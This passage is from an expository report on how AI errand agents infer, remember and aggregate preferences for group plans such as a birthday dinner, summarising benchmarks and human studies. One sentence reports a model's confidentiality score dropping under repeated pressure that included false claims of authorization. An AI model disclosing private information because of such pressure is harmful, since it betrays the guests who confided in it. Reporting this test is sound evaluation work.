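Testing how an agent handles an unformed wish is harder. A designer could tell the simulated user that it has no opinion on speeches, but the language model playing the user would then have to improvise an undecided person's responses to suggestions, and nobody could be sure they were realistic. A more modest test would score only the agent's behavior. Researchers could have the simulated user say "I don't know" about speeches, then check whether the agent explains the choice fairly, records which ideas were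 its own, and leaves the question open for as long as the booking allows.

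## Tests of inferring wishes from memory and past behavior

An agent that has worked for the same user for a year may not have to ask about the grandmother's wheelchair, because the user mentioned it when booking a Christmas lunch. The agent could also draw on past purchases, a written profile, or general knowledge of what similar people want. Inferring wishes this way takes no effort from the user and avoids questions that could push them toward an answer.

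To infer wishes from memory and past behavior, the agent has to record what it learns, retrieve it later, judge whether it matters this time, and apply it to the plan. For example, it might have recorded that the user once complained about a fish lunch at work and that the sister loves oysters.

| Step | In the birthday dinner | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Saves "dislikes seafood" | The note leaves out whose dislike it is |
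| Retrieve | Searches its notes for restaurants and parties | It misses a message about the grandmother's hip, which mentioned neither |
| Judge relevance | Decides which notes matter for this dinner | It rules out the sister's favorite oyster bar |
| Apply | Chooses a restaurant | It finds the note about quiet rooms, then books a loud place with a discount badge |

### Keeping and finding the right notes

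*HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that records where each preference applies and whether it is still current. When a user takes back a preference, the system marks the record as retracted instead of deleting it. In one worked case, this helped the agent recognize the abandoned preference in three different wordings and avoid it. In another, the user requested a purchase without giving details, and the agent filled in the exact brand, flavor, size and address from its records. When the product was out of stock, the agent found an alternative in the user's history. Two selected cases can't show how often this works, but recording where a preference applies would help with the seafood note, which should apply only to the user's own meals.

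Agents often retrieve the right memory and still answer wrongly. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested seven memory systems on tasks where an old belief or preference could mislead the agent. With the small model Qwen3-8B, three of these systems had retrieved the relevant memory in 61 to 62 percent of their errors. A-Mem nearly always retrieved both the old and new versions of a changed preference, but the model answered only 24 percent of those questions correctly. With Mem0, accuracy was 53 percent when it retrieved only the new version and 26 percent when it retrieved both.

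Part of the problem was the small model, Qwen3-8B. When it could read the whole conversation, it answered 28 percent of the questions about changed preferences correctly, compared with 78 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### True preferences that don't apply

The seafood note is accurate, and a search for relevant notes will find it because it concerns restaurants, but it still shouldn't determine where the sister celebrates. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot misuses of personal information, includes several errors of this kind. In one, a parent planning a child's birthday says budget is not a concern, but the assistant infers the opposite because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas.

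People are much better than older models at recognizing when to ignore a remembered preference. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) paired everyday requests with a remembered preference and asked whether the preference should play no part in the answer, support it or dominate it. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help them sleep. Human annotators judged 95 percent of the cases correctly, against 38 to 66 percent for four models up to GPT-5. In cases where the preference should be ignored, people were correct 86 percent of the time and the models 6 to 38 percent.

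Newer models can often recognize the right answer, but they seldom write it themselves. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the preference and the request stay the same, but the circumstances change, such as who the recommendation is for or how much time there is. The preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. The models first chose among four replies, then wrote their own. The table shows four of the eight models.

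| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

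Memory seems to cause most of these mistakes. Six of the models also answered without the stored notes. In situations where the preference didn't apply, their average reliance on it, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 65–84 to 8–16. For someone else's party, an agent with no memory of the user might do better than one that remembers everything.

The written scores are harsh in one respect, because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered a different option for each situation, such as one place if the user is alone and another if they have company. They did this to make the models commit to one option, but in an errand such an answer is often helpful because the user can choose.

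Warnings to the model have mixed results. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing both answers from 18 to 27 percent. But when Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its scores on tasks where memory should have helped fell by 13 to 21 percent. *BenchPreS* (2026) suggests that models apply preferences where they don't belong because training appears to emphasize following preferences and gives little guidance on when to withhold them. In the paper's successful cases, models tended to list the stored preferences, check each one against the recipient and the task, and exclude those that didn't fit.

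Feng and colleagues propose that the agent also consider how the user phrased the request:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first factor on the right is how likely a user with that intent would be to write this request. The second is how plausible the intent is given what the agent remembers. If the user had wanted a party without seafood, they would probably have mentioned it, so their silence suggests the note doesn't matter. The method fixed about 80 percent of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

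However, it treats silence as evidence, and Bond and colleagues found in experiments that people fail to mention about half of what matters to them. A user with a shellfish allergy could easily forget to mention it while thinking about their sister. The user will also be eating at the party, so even the plain dislike is of some use, because the agent can check that the oyster bar serves something else.

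### Preferences that change over months

Notes can also go out of date without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. When a life event changes a user's preferences, the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. A model reads the whole history and must pick the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

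The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a user would run into this problem.

The results also don't show that models were mostly stuck on old preferences. Of the wrong answers, 29 percent matched the old preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if wrong answers had been evenly spread. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones.

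A smaller test of two newer models gives better evidence. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent with the full history. They did no better with only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively, and an agent could get that information by asking.

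Searching the history is unlikely to help, because news of a life event often has little in common with the question it affects. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of the questions, slightly less often than picking at random (22.1 percent). If the sister recently had twins, the message announcing their birth probably didn't mention restaurants, but having twins may well affect how late she wants to stay out.

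People can often guess such consequences. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, their majority choice matched the intended new preference on 87 percent of 60 questions. But each question has only one correct new preference, which a language model wrote. A real mother of twins might want to be home by nine, or she might want to stay out late because she rarely can.

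To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterward. After 17.5 percent of the 470 experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may have been unrelated to the experience, since people's ratings of job features shifted within minutes in the experiments by Simon and colleagues.

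The simulation uses a slightly lower rate of 15 percent. If events were independent, the chance that at least one of five had changed something would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. So a note that is reliable after any one event can easily be doubtful after a year of them, though most of the user's other preferences will have stayed the same.

### The reason behind a choice

An agent can infer the wrong preference even from recent choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, these doctors all practice family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants a family doctor and steer them away from a specialist who explains treatments equally well.

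Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine models a series of a user's choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with a surface feature, such as formal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an option with the value but not the feature or one with the feature but not the value. They predicted the option with the value 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Telling them to go by the value raised this only to 33 percent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

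The models showed a clear tendency, but it may not have been a mistake. Every example fitted both explanations equally well, which is probably why 40 examples helped no more than five. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the option with the value isn't always reasonable. People chose that option 91 percent of the time in a related check, but they had been told which value the user cared about, so the study doesn't show whether they would have inferred it from the user's choices. The models tested were also from 2024 and 2025.

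If a user's last five group dinners were all in quiet Italian restaurants, an errand agent can't tell from those dinners alone whether the user cares more about the quiet or the food. It could find out by offering a quiet Thai restaurant and a lively Italian one. The user's choice would reveal more than a sixth quiet Italian dinner.

An agent that has been told what a user values may still not act on it. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave four agents everyday tasks on copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing websites. The instructions described a value the user held, such as frugality or tradition, or a concrete preference, such as vegan food. The agents' choices generally shifted toward what the user wanted, but the websites influenced them too. For a frugal user, agents chose the first headphones with a discount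 badge even when comparable ones without a badge were cheaper. For a user who valued tradition, an agent planned to look for a family-owned café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

These examples don't show how often a badge overrides a value. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did find that agents searched less when badges were present. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it took an average of 2.6 steps with badges and 5.9 without them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap, although the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

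When the instructions included no values or preferences, the agents tended to choose cheap and highly rated products. If such a purchase goes into the user's history, an agent may later take it as evidence that the user likes to save money, when it only reflected the agent's default.

### What most people would choose

If an agent has no useful notes, it can fall back on what people in general prefer. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can predict such preferences in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories that differed in income, age at death, work, family and other details, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, with only the instruction to answer as an adult living in the United States.

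Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.36 compared with 0.22. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, GPT-5.4's correlations correspond to roughly 66 to 68 percent agreement. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice only 74 percent of the time.

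Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate random answers from real differences in taste. They estimate that people behave as if they answer at random about 30 percent of the time, and that about 80 percent of people truly prefer the same story in an average pair. We can use these estimates to calculate how well different kinds of knowledge would predict people's choices.

| What the prediction relies on | Share of choices predicted |
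| --- | --- |
| A stranger's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's choice | 66–68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what the majority prefers | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge of what this person prefers | 85% |

The last figure is 85 percent because half of the random answers would match the person's real preference by luck (70 + 15). GPT-5.4 is already close to the highest score possible from knowing only what the majority prefers. The remaining 14 points depend on knowing the individual, and in an average pair, one person in five truly prefers the less popular story.

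A profile didn't provide that knowledge. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, its choices changed considerably but hardly became more accurate. Adding answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, hardship and similar matters made little difference overall. An agent that plans a quieter party because the sister is turning forty could be making the same kind of mistake, changing the plan to suit her age without bringing it any closer to what she wants.

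A person's own earlier choices seem more useful, at least for predicting similar ones, as in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, though choosing a lottery is much simpler than deciding how to live.

Strangers are also a low standard for a birthday planner. The user has known his sister for decades and should be able to predict her tastes better than a stranger could, though the life-story study didn't test friends or relatives. But a brother who hates oysters might rule out the oyster bar on his own by assuming his sister shares his taste.

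### When to rely on memory and when to ask

Inference works best for things users buy repeatedly for themselves, such as a brand of coffee or an aisle seat. The agent has many examples, the situation hardly changes, and a question would be tiresome. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts it as an error for an assistant to ask something the user has already answered ("over-probing"), or to base a response on an assumption about the user without saying that it is one. An agent can avoid both by writing, "I've looked for somewhere quiet, as you wanted for Dad's retirement dinner. Tell me if that's wrong for this one."

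An agent that relies on memory avoids leading questions, but it still influences users by choosing what they see. If it remembers that a user likes Italian restaurants and shows only those, the user will keep choosing them, and the remembered preference will look more reliable each time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for "personalization fatigue", in which a system keeps returning to a preference it has already served many times. An occasional suggestion from outside the pattern gives the user something new and lets the agent check whether the pattern still holds.

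The most helpful notes are often the most intimate. An agent seating twelve people at a party would do better if it knew about the grandmother's health, the cousins' quarrel and who is short of money. Most of these facts are about people who never agreed to let an agent store them. The facts could leak, and Feng and colleagues warn that more precise use of memory could also make profiling and manipulation easier. The user can supply such a fact when it matters, and the agent doesn't need to keep it after the party.

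How the agent should use a note depends largely on what happens if the note is wrong:

| What the agent remembers | How to use it for the dinner |
| --- | --- |
| The user dislikes seafood | Keep the oyster bar on the list, but check that it serves other dishes |
| The grandmother was in a wheelchair at Christmas | Look for step-free access without asking, since it does no harm if she has recovered |
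| The user's last five group dinners were at quiet Italian restaurants | Offer a quiet restaurant of another kind beside an Italian one |
| The sister loved a loud tapas bar three years ago, before the twins | Ask the user whether she would still enjoy it |

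## Planning for several people at once

An agent can ask the user whether the sister still likes loud tapas bars, but the user is only one of twelve people at the dinner. This kind of errand involves three roles: the host instructs the agent, the payer covers the bill, and the guests attend. One person can fill all three. But suppose the user wants a surprise party for twelve, the sister would prefer a quiet meal for six, and their parents are paying and would rather spend $700 than $900. The sister's wishes matter most, but the agent has to guess them because nobody can ask her without spoiling the surprise.

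The agent works for the host, which is a good reason to let the host decide what kind of evening it should be. It isn't a good reason to let the host decide everything. A sensible division might look like this:

| Role | What their wishes should settle | If they haven't stated them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | The purpose, the guest list and the final choice | Ask, or state an assumption |
| Payer | The most the evening may cost | Confirm before paying a deposit |
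| Guests | What they can eat, reach and afford | Ask wherever a mistake could hurt or exclude someone |
| Guest of honor | As much of the style as the host will allow | Ask the host, or a friend who can keep a secret |

If the agent has reason to think the sister would hate a surprise, it should tell the host once and then do as the host decides, rather than quietly plan the dinner for six.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express the general problem as a weighted sum with limits:

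maximize Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), choosing a only from the actions that the rules allow

Here Uᵢ(a) is how good action a is for person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The nut allergy, the step-free entrance and the parents' ceiling belong in the rules, where other people's enjoyment can't outweigh them, while tastes belong in the sum. The formula doesn't specify the weights, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to choose them when people's claims differ. The agent also has to avoid counting the sister's enjoyment twice, because it is much of what the host wants from the evening.

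### Four friends and two trips

Suppose four friends rate two trips out of ten.

| | Ratings | Sum | Average | Lowest | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip X | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 28 | 7 | 1 | 729 |
| Trip Y | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 1,296 |

Adding up the ratings favors X. The worst-off rule, which researchers call "least misery", picks the trip whose lowest rating is higher, so it favors Y. If each friend has a veto, the fourth will probably use it against X, which leaves Y. But if a veto meant that nobody went anywhere, and the fourth friend rated staying home at 0, they would be slightly better off accepting X.

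The sum works better if the friends travel together every year and a different one is unlucky each time, because everyone then averages 7 with trips like X and only 6 with trips like Y. This argument fails if the same friend always loses, perhaps because they have the least money. The worst-off rule would still choose Y if all four rated it 2, so three people would give up a wonderful trip to raise one person's rating from 1 to 2.

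Masthoff and Gatt's *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment* gives an example in which three people have time for six items out of ten. Averaging selects an item that two people rate 10 and the third rates 1, while the worst-off rule leaves it out. Masthoff and Gatt report that multiplying the ratings did best at satisfying everyone in an earlier experiment. Multiplication also favors Y in the table above, but it would switch to X if the fourth friend's rating of X rose from 1 to 2.

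### Comparing one person's nine with another's

Except for the veto, these rules assume that a 9 from one friend means as much as a 9 from another, but some people give high numbers to everything. An agent could correct for this by stretching each person's ratings so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10. Three friends would then give X a 10 and Y a 0, and the fourth would do the reverse. The sum would favor X by 30 to 10, and the worst-off rule couldn't choose between the trips, because each would have a lowest rating of 0. Masthoff and Gatt acknowledge that their own rescaling method treats someone who rates everything 10 the same as someone who rates everything 5. The first person might be happier with every option, or might just give higher numbers.

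Group chats make the comparison harder. The laboratory experiments showed that a person's rating can depend on how someone asks for it, and in a chat no two people are asked under quite the same conditions. The first friend rates trip X without seeing any other answer, while the fourth has just read three nines. If the fourth friend writes "6, I guess" to keep the peace, X beats Y on the sum and ties with it on the lowest rating, and the recorded ratings don't show that this friend actually thinks less of X.

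People can also exaggerate their preferences. On a scale from 0 to 10, the fourth friend could give X a 0 and Y a 10, and Y would have the higher total, 28 to 27. Under the worst-off rule, any of the other three could get X chosen by giving Y a 0.

Agents can partly avoid these problems by asking about concrete consequences. Answers to "Would you still come if we picked X?" are easier to compare between people than scores, because staying home means much the same thing whoever does it.

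### Who picks the rule

An agent that turns conflicting ratings into one recommendation has in effect chosen a rule for combining them. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In each case, the option with the highest total (the sum rule) differed from the option whose lower rating was highest (the worst-off rule). In one case, the person asking rated option C at 1 and the other person rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4, so C had the higher total but D did better under the worst-off rule. Half of the cases used invented ratings and half used real film ratings.

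| Model | Picked an option without asking | Picks matching the sum, invented ratings | Picks matching the sum, film ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 96% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96% | 59% | 61% |

The models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use. Without that instruction, they seldom raised the question of which rule applied, and answers varied with the model and the kind of ratings. Repeating an identical request changed the answer in 8 to 20 percent of cases.

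When the request included a sentence telling the model not to decide how to trade off the users' preferences, and to consult them if reasonable approaches differed, all three models asked in almost every case instead of choosing silently. They still recommended an option 83 to 100 percent of the time when it was both people's favorite, so they weren't simply refusing to make recommendations. But in the example with options C and D, the person who would choose the rule is one of the two people affected, and can see which rule suits them. An agent that asks only the host gives the host the same advantage over the guests.

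### A group chat with simulated travelers

Du's models received everyone's ratings at the start, but in *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), the agent has to find out what people want before it can balance their wishes. The benchmark contains 650 trips within China for 22 types of group, such as couples, college roommates and three-generation families. Groups have two to six members, and language models play the travelers in a shared chat. About 77 percent of the trips involve at least one conflict, with an average of 7.5 conflicts per trip.

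Each preference has one of four strengths. A plan earns 2 points for including something a traveler *must* have and 1 for something they *prefer*. It loses 1 point for including something they want to *avoid* and 2 for something they *reject*. It also loses 2 points if it exceeds a traveler's budget or daily activity limit. Travelers express these strengths through their tone, so the agent has to distinguish "I'd rather not" from "absolutely not".

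The test keeps three tables for each traveler. The first contains their original preferences, the second what the agent believes they want, and the third their preferences after any compromises they accept. Comparing the second and third tables shows how much the agent learned, including whether it noticed that someone had compromised.

When wishes conflict, the agent can ask a traveler to compromise, though only some will agree, and none more than twice. It can also split the group for an activity, as long as everyone shares the same hotel and the same transport between cities. The final scores are

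group utility = [Σuᵢ − Σ(K − 1)] / N
group fairness = 100 × lowest uᵢ / highest uᵢ

where uᵢ is a traveler's points, N is the number of travelers and K is the number of subgroups at each split.

If the four friends' ratings were points, trip X would have a utility of 7 and a fairness of 11, and trip Y would have 6 and 100. Suppose the group takes trip X but splits up once so that the fourth friend can skip the part they hate and ends up with 6 points. The utility is then (9 + 9 + 9 + 6 − 1) / 4 = 8, higher than for either trip, and the fairness is 67. The penalty for splitting is only a quarter of a point each, which could easily be too small for friends who came to spend time together.

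The fairness score has a weakness, since a plan that gives everybody only 1 point gets a perfect 100. The scoring also relies on an assumption about how to compare people. Every "must" is worth 2 points no matter who says it, and a traveler with more wishes can earn more points.

| Model | Group utility | Preferences learned | Fairness | Valid plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64% | 54 | 8% |
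| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31% | 52 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30% | 45 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 7.35 | 26% | 49 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31% | 48 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 | 21% | 42 | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 6.20 | 18% | 49 | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 6.12 | 18% | 42 | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 5.72 | 22% | 48 | 0% |

Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned more than a third of what the travelers wanted. An agent can handle the conversation well and still plan a mediocre trip. GPT-5.1, which is now a year old, came second when another model judged the quality of the process, including how well the agent handled the conversation, but only fifth on group utility.

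The agents rarely negotiated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.65 compromises per trip and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.26, far fewer than the number of conflicts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents often plan around a conflict they can see and overlook others because they never learned the preferences involved.

### Why so few plans were valid

No model produced valid plans more than about 12 percent of the time. A valid plan has to pass nine checks, on things like opening hours, hotels, costs and transport. One error fails the whole plan, and the agent can't revise it.

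Most of the errors were missing entries for local transport, such as the walk from a museum to a restaurant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 of these in 1,950 runs, or more than 21 per run. If a careful agent recorded each connection correctly 95 percent of the time and a trip had 40 of them, only about 13 percent of its plans would have no gaps, and the rest would fail under an all-or-nothing rule.

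Cheng and colleagues contrast these results with tests for single travelers, where reported pass rates exceed 97 percent on one test and the strongest models approach 80 percent on another. But the 97 percent came from methods that use a solver, which is software that searches systematically for a plan that meets every constraint. The tests also check different things, and *GroupTravelBench* has no single-traveler results to compare because its smallest group has two people. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference is due to planning for a group. Failures also differ in severity, since a family could cope with a missing walk much more easily than with a forgotten allergy.

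DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned 76 percent of preferences in groups of two and 57 percent in groups of six. Across the models, fairness fell from about 75 to about 35 over the same range. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is usually wider among six people than between two. Larger groups also took longer trips. The drop is still consistent with agents overlooking more people as the group grows.

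Two other 2026 studies had similar results. In Kikuta's *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three simulated travelers planned a trip together, each acting as an agent that could search, propose and vote. When their preferences matched, a model judging the final plans gave scores of 4 out of 10 or lower for only 0.7 percent of travelers. When their preferences conflicted, the share rose to 11.3 percent, although 94 percent of the meetings still ended in agreement. In one such meeting, a traveler called Elena gave in after the others repeatedly rejected her proposals, then rated the trip 3. Yang and colleagues had 26 models schedule meetings for several simulated people. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80 percent of the time overall, 85 percent when people disclosed all their constraints and 75 percent when they disclosed only some. A birthday dinner should be harder to plan than a meeting, because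 the agent has to consider how much each guest likes an option as well as whether it works for them.

### What people say in front of each other

Guests may answer differently when others can see their answers. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared about 345,000 scheduling polls in which people could see earlier answers with 7,390 in which they couldn't. On average, people marked 53 percent of the times as available in open polls and 39 percent in hidden ones.

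The extra approvals went mostly to times that were already very popular or very unpopular. People who approve a popular time may really be accommodating the group. For example, someone might move a dentist's appointment after seeing that everyone else is free on Saturday. Zou and colleagues think people approve unpopular times to look cooperative, knowing those times are unlikely to win. An agent that takes these answers literally could pick a date that several people never expected to keep.

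The organizers chose whether to hide the answers, so the polls with hidden answers and those with visible ones may have been for different kinds of events. That could explain the difference in averages more easily than the pattern across times. People can also choose when to answer. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) describes a tension between voting early to influence others and waiting to see whether voting is still worth the trouble.

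People conform on matters of taste too. In *Conformity Behavior in Group Playlist Creation*, Bauer and Ferwerda (2020) asked 93 people to build a playlist, each in a group with four bots. A song needed unanimous approval, and people could change their vote after seeing the others'. A single "no" reduced support for a song they had liked, but it took a majority in favor to change their minds about one they had disliked. Because that "no" already kept the song off the list, people gained nothing by switching, except perhaps not standing out. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without seeing other votes, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The results suggest that one early complaint in a host's group chat could rule out a restaurant most guests would have enjoyed.

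Some guests give no useful answer when asked what they want. *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (2020) found that people who ask others for a preference want to hear one, but the people they ask tend to say things like "anywhere". The American Marketing Association's 2021 summary of the same title adds that this happens in groups as well as pairs. Across six studies, *You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2023) found that people who hear "I have no preference" suspect a hidden one. They try to accommodate what they guess it is, so they choose something they like less themselves and enjoy it less.

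An agent may make the opposite mistake and leave out the silent person. If the fourth friend says "whatever you all want" and the agent averages the other three ratings, trip X scores 9 and trip Y scores 6. X also wins under the worst-off rule, and nobody has vetoed it.

Asking people what they would rule out may work better. In an interview in *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters* (Lanzrath and Holz, 2023), researchers advise people with no favorite to veto a few options or describe what they generally like. In a poster, Wang (2024) also found that joint decisions were easier when someone rejected an unpopular option than when they expressed no preference.

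Vetoes can eliminate most options in a large group. If each of twelve guests has a 10 percent chance of vetoing any given restaurant, only about 28 percent of restaurants will remain. If the chance is 20 percent, about 7 percent will. The agent should therefore ask the guests at a large dinner what they *can't* eat, reach or afford, and leave dislikes to the weighted sum.

### Asking each guest privately

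A private message lets a guest answer before hearing what everyone else thinks. It also lets them mention things they wouldn't post in the group chat, such as being short of money or not wanting to sit beside a cousin. Bond and colleagues likewise advise group members to list their objectives separately before talking.

When guests answer privately, the group loses some useful coordination. A guest with a dentist's appointment, for example, won't know that moving it would let everyone come. The agent can recover most of this coordination by asking privately first and then showing the whole group two or three options that meet everyone's limits.

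Messaging every guest also takes effort. Each of the eleven guests might need only a minute to reply, but the agent has to chase those who don't, and the host may not want an AI contacting the whole family. For a surprise party, each message is another chance for the secret to get out. One question to everybody about food, access and cost is probably worth that risk, but a survey about decor isn't.

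Guests also need to know who will see their answers. Doodle's *Why can I not see the votes in a hidden group poll?* explains that a hidden poll conceals answers from other participants but always shows them to the organizer. That doesn't help a guest who would be embarrassed to tell the host that $75 is too much. An agent could also keep the answer from the host, but it would then be withholding information from the person it works for. It should agree with the host on who will see the answers before it writes to any guests, and then tell the guests what to expect.

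Even then, the agent has to keep its promise throughout a long conversation, because relatives ask follow-up questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests of access to confidential information, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, under pressure that included false claims of authorization. Relatives are less likely to use that kind of deception.

A plan can also reveal whose preferences shaped it. If the agent tells four friends that "someone needs a cheaper hotel", the other three may easily guess who it was. Masthoff and Gatt propose adding an imaginary member to the group so that nobody can trace an unusual choice to a real person. An errand agent shouldn't invent a guest, but it can ask everyone for their price limit and then show only restaurants that fit the lowest one. The host has to accept in advance that the agent may not explain why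 a particular restaurant is missing from the list.

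## Studies of real people planning with AI and with human experts

A travel agent's ordinary work includes finding out what four friends can afford and telling one of them that their idea won't work. ("Travel agent" here always means a human professional.) For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents about how they work with clients, and eight travelers who plan their own trips. The travelers also spent about half an hour with each of two AI planners, Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip builder, starting with a trip they had in mind.

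### How travel agents draw out wishes

Sun and colleagues trace what shapes a trip to three sources. Some influences come from the destination, as when one traveler moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. Others come from the traveler. Of two people returning to cities they knew, one wanted to see the old places again and the other wanted to avoid them. The rest come from the plan itself, because each part affects which other parts would suit it. For example, one traveler told an AI planner that he liked museums and got four museum visits in three days.

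No opening request could cover that last source, since nobody thinks to write "at most two museums" before seeing a plan with four.

The interviews also yielded eleven things that people do with wishes and limits while planning:

| Action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Specify | Fill in a form or set a search filter |
| Discover | Read the itinerary of someone else who traveled with their parents |
| Infer | Ask about a memorable past trip |
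| Refine | Ask whether "hiking" means paved paths or dirt trails in the mountains |
| Visualize | Put a child's nap times on the timetable |
| Anchor | Fix the day on the island first and arrange the rest around it |
| Explain | Put the spa photo in the proposal for a client who cares about the spa |
| Evaluate | Point out that four days is too short for the Maldives |
| Detect conflicts | Notice that a waterfall is in the south when the traveler wants to stay in the north |
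| Narrow the options | Look only for places where the maples will still be red |
| Defer | Choose restaurants on the spot, after long waits on an earlier trip |

Most planning software relies on users to specify their preferences, which worked poorly even for the travel agents, whose clients often ignored the forms. One travel agent instead asks new clients about a memorable experience on a past trip. When a client described an unusual dinner in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. People can tell a story more easily than they can list their preferences, but a story can have more than one explanation. The dinner may have been memorable because of the company, so an AI agent that uses this method should ask what made it good.

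Travel agents also talked through vague words with travelers, whereas the AI planners tended to pick one meaning. A traveler who ticked "nature" got beaches, which he didn't count as nature, and another who asked for short trails got bike trails. Sometimes a concrete detail makes the meaning clear without anyone having to ask. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out as soon as she read a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to.

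Planners sometimes need to challenge a request. One group bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics just to go sightseeing, and their travel agent had to explain that they wouldn't get near the Eiffel Tower. The AI planners rarely questioned requests. When a traveler asked Gemini to plan a trip around a conference, it filled the conference hours with leisure activities.

Leaving decisions open takes judgment, because some choices get more expensive with time. Travel agents pressed clients to settle flights and other scarce bookings early, while the rest of the itinerary was still under discussion, but kept alternatives ready for the days of the trip.

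The complaints about AI are dated, because the travelers tried the planners in the summer of 2024. A current agent with a map would probably notice that the waterfall was in the south. The travelers also had never planned a trip with AI before, and they had only half an hour for something that usually takes days or weeks. The account of what travel agents do should stay accurate for longer, but it relies on the agents' own descriptions. Sun and colleagues invited travel agents with good online reviews and didn't interview their clients, so the study can't show that asking about a memorable trip leads to a better trip.

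A skilled travel agent is a high standard to compare AI against, because many people plan alone. The University of Surrey's *AI could make holiday planning easier for overwhelmed travellers* reports on interviews with UK adults who had used generative AI for a real or recent trip. The benefits were clearest for people who found planning hard, some of whom might otherwise have put it off or given up.

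### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

Developers usually judge which plans serve users well by showing people two plans and asking which they prefer. Balepur and colleagues used an interface called Planorama to test whether people can tell which plan is more helpful. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 multi-step math and trivia questions, without giving away the answers. The 126 participants first said which plan they thought would help them more, then had three minutes to follow one of the two, chosen at random, using a calculator or web search.

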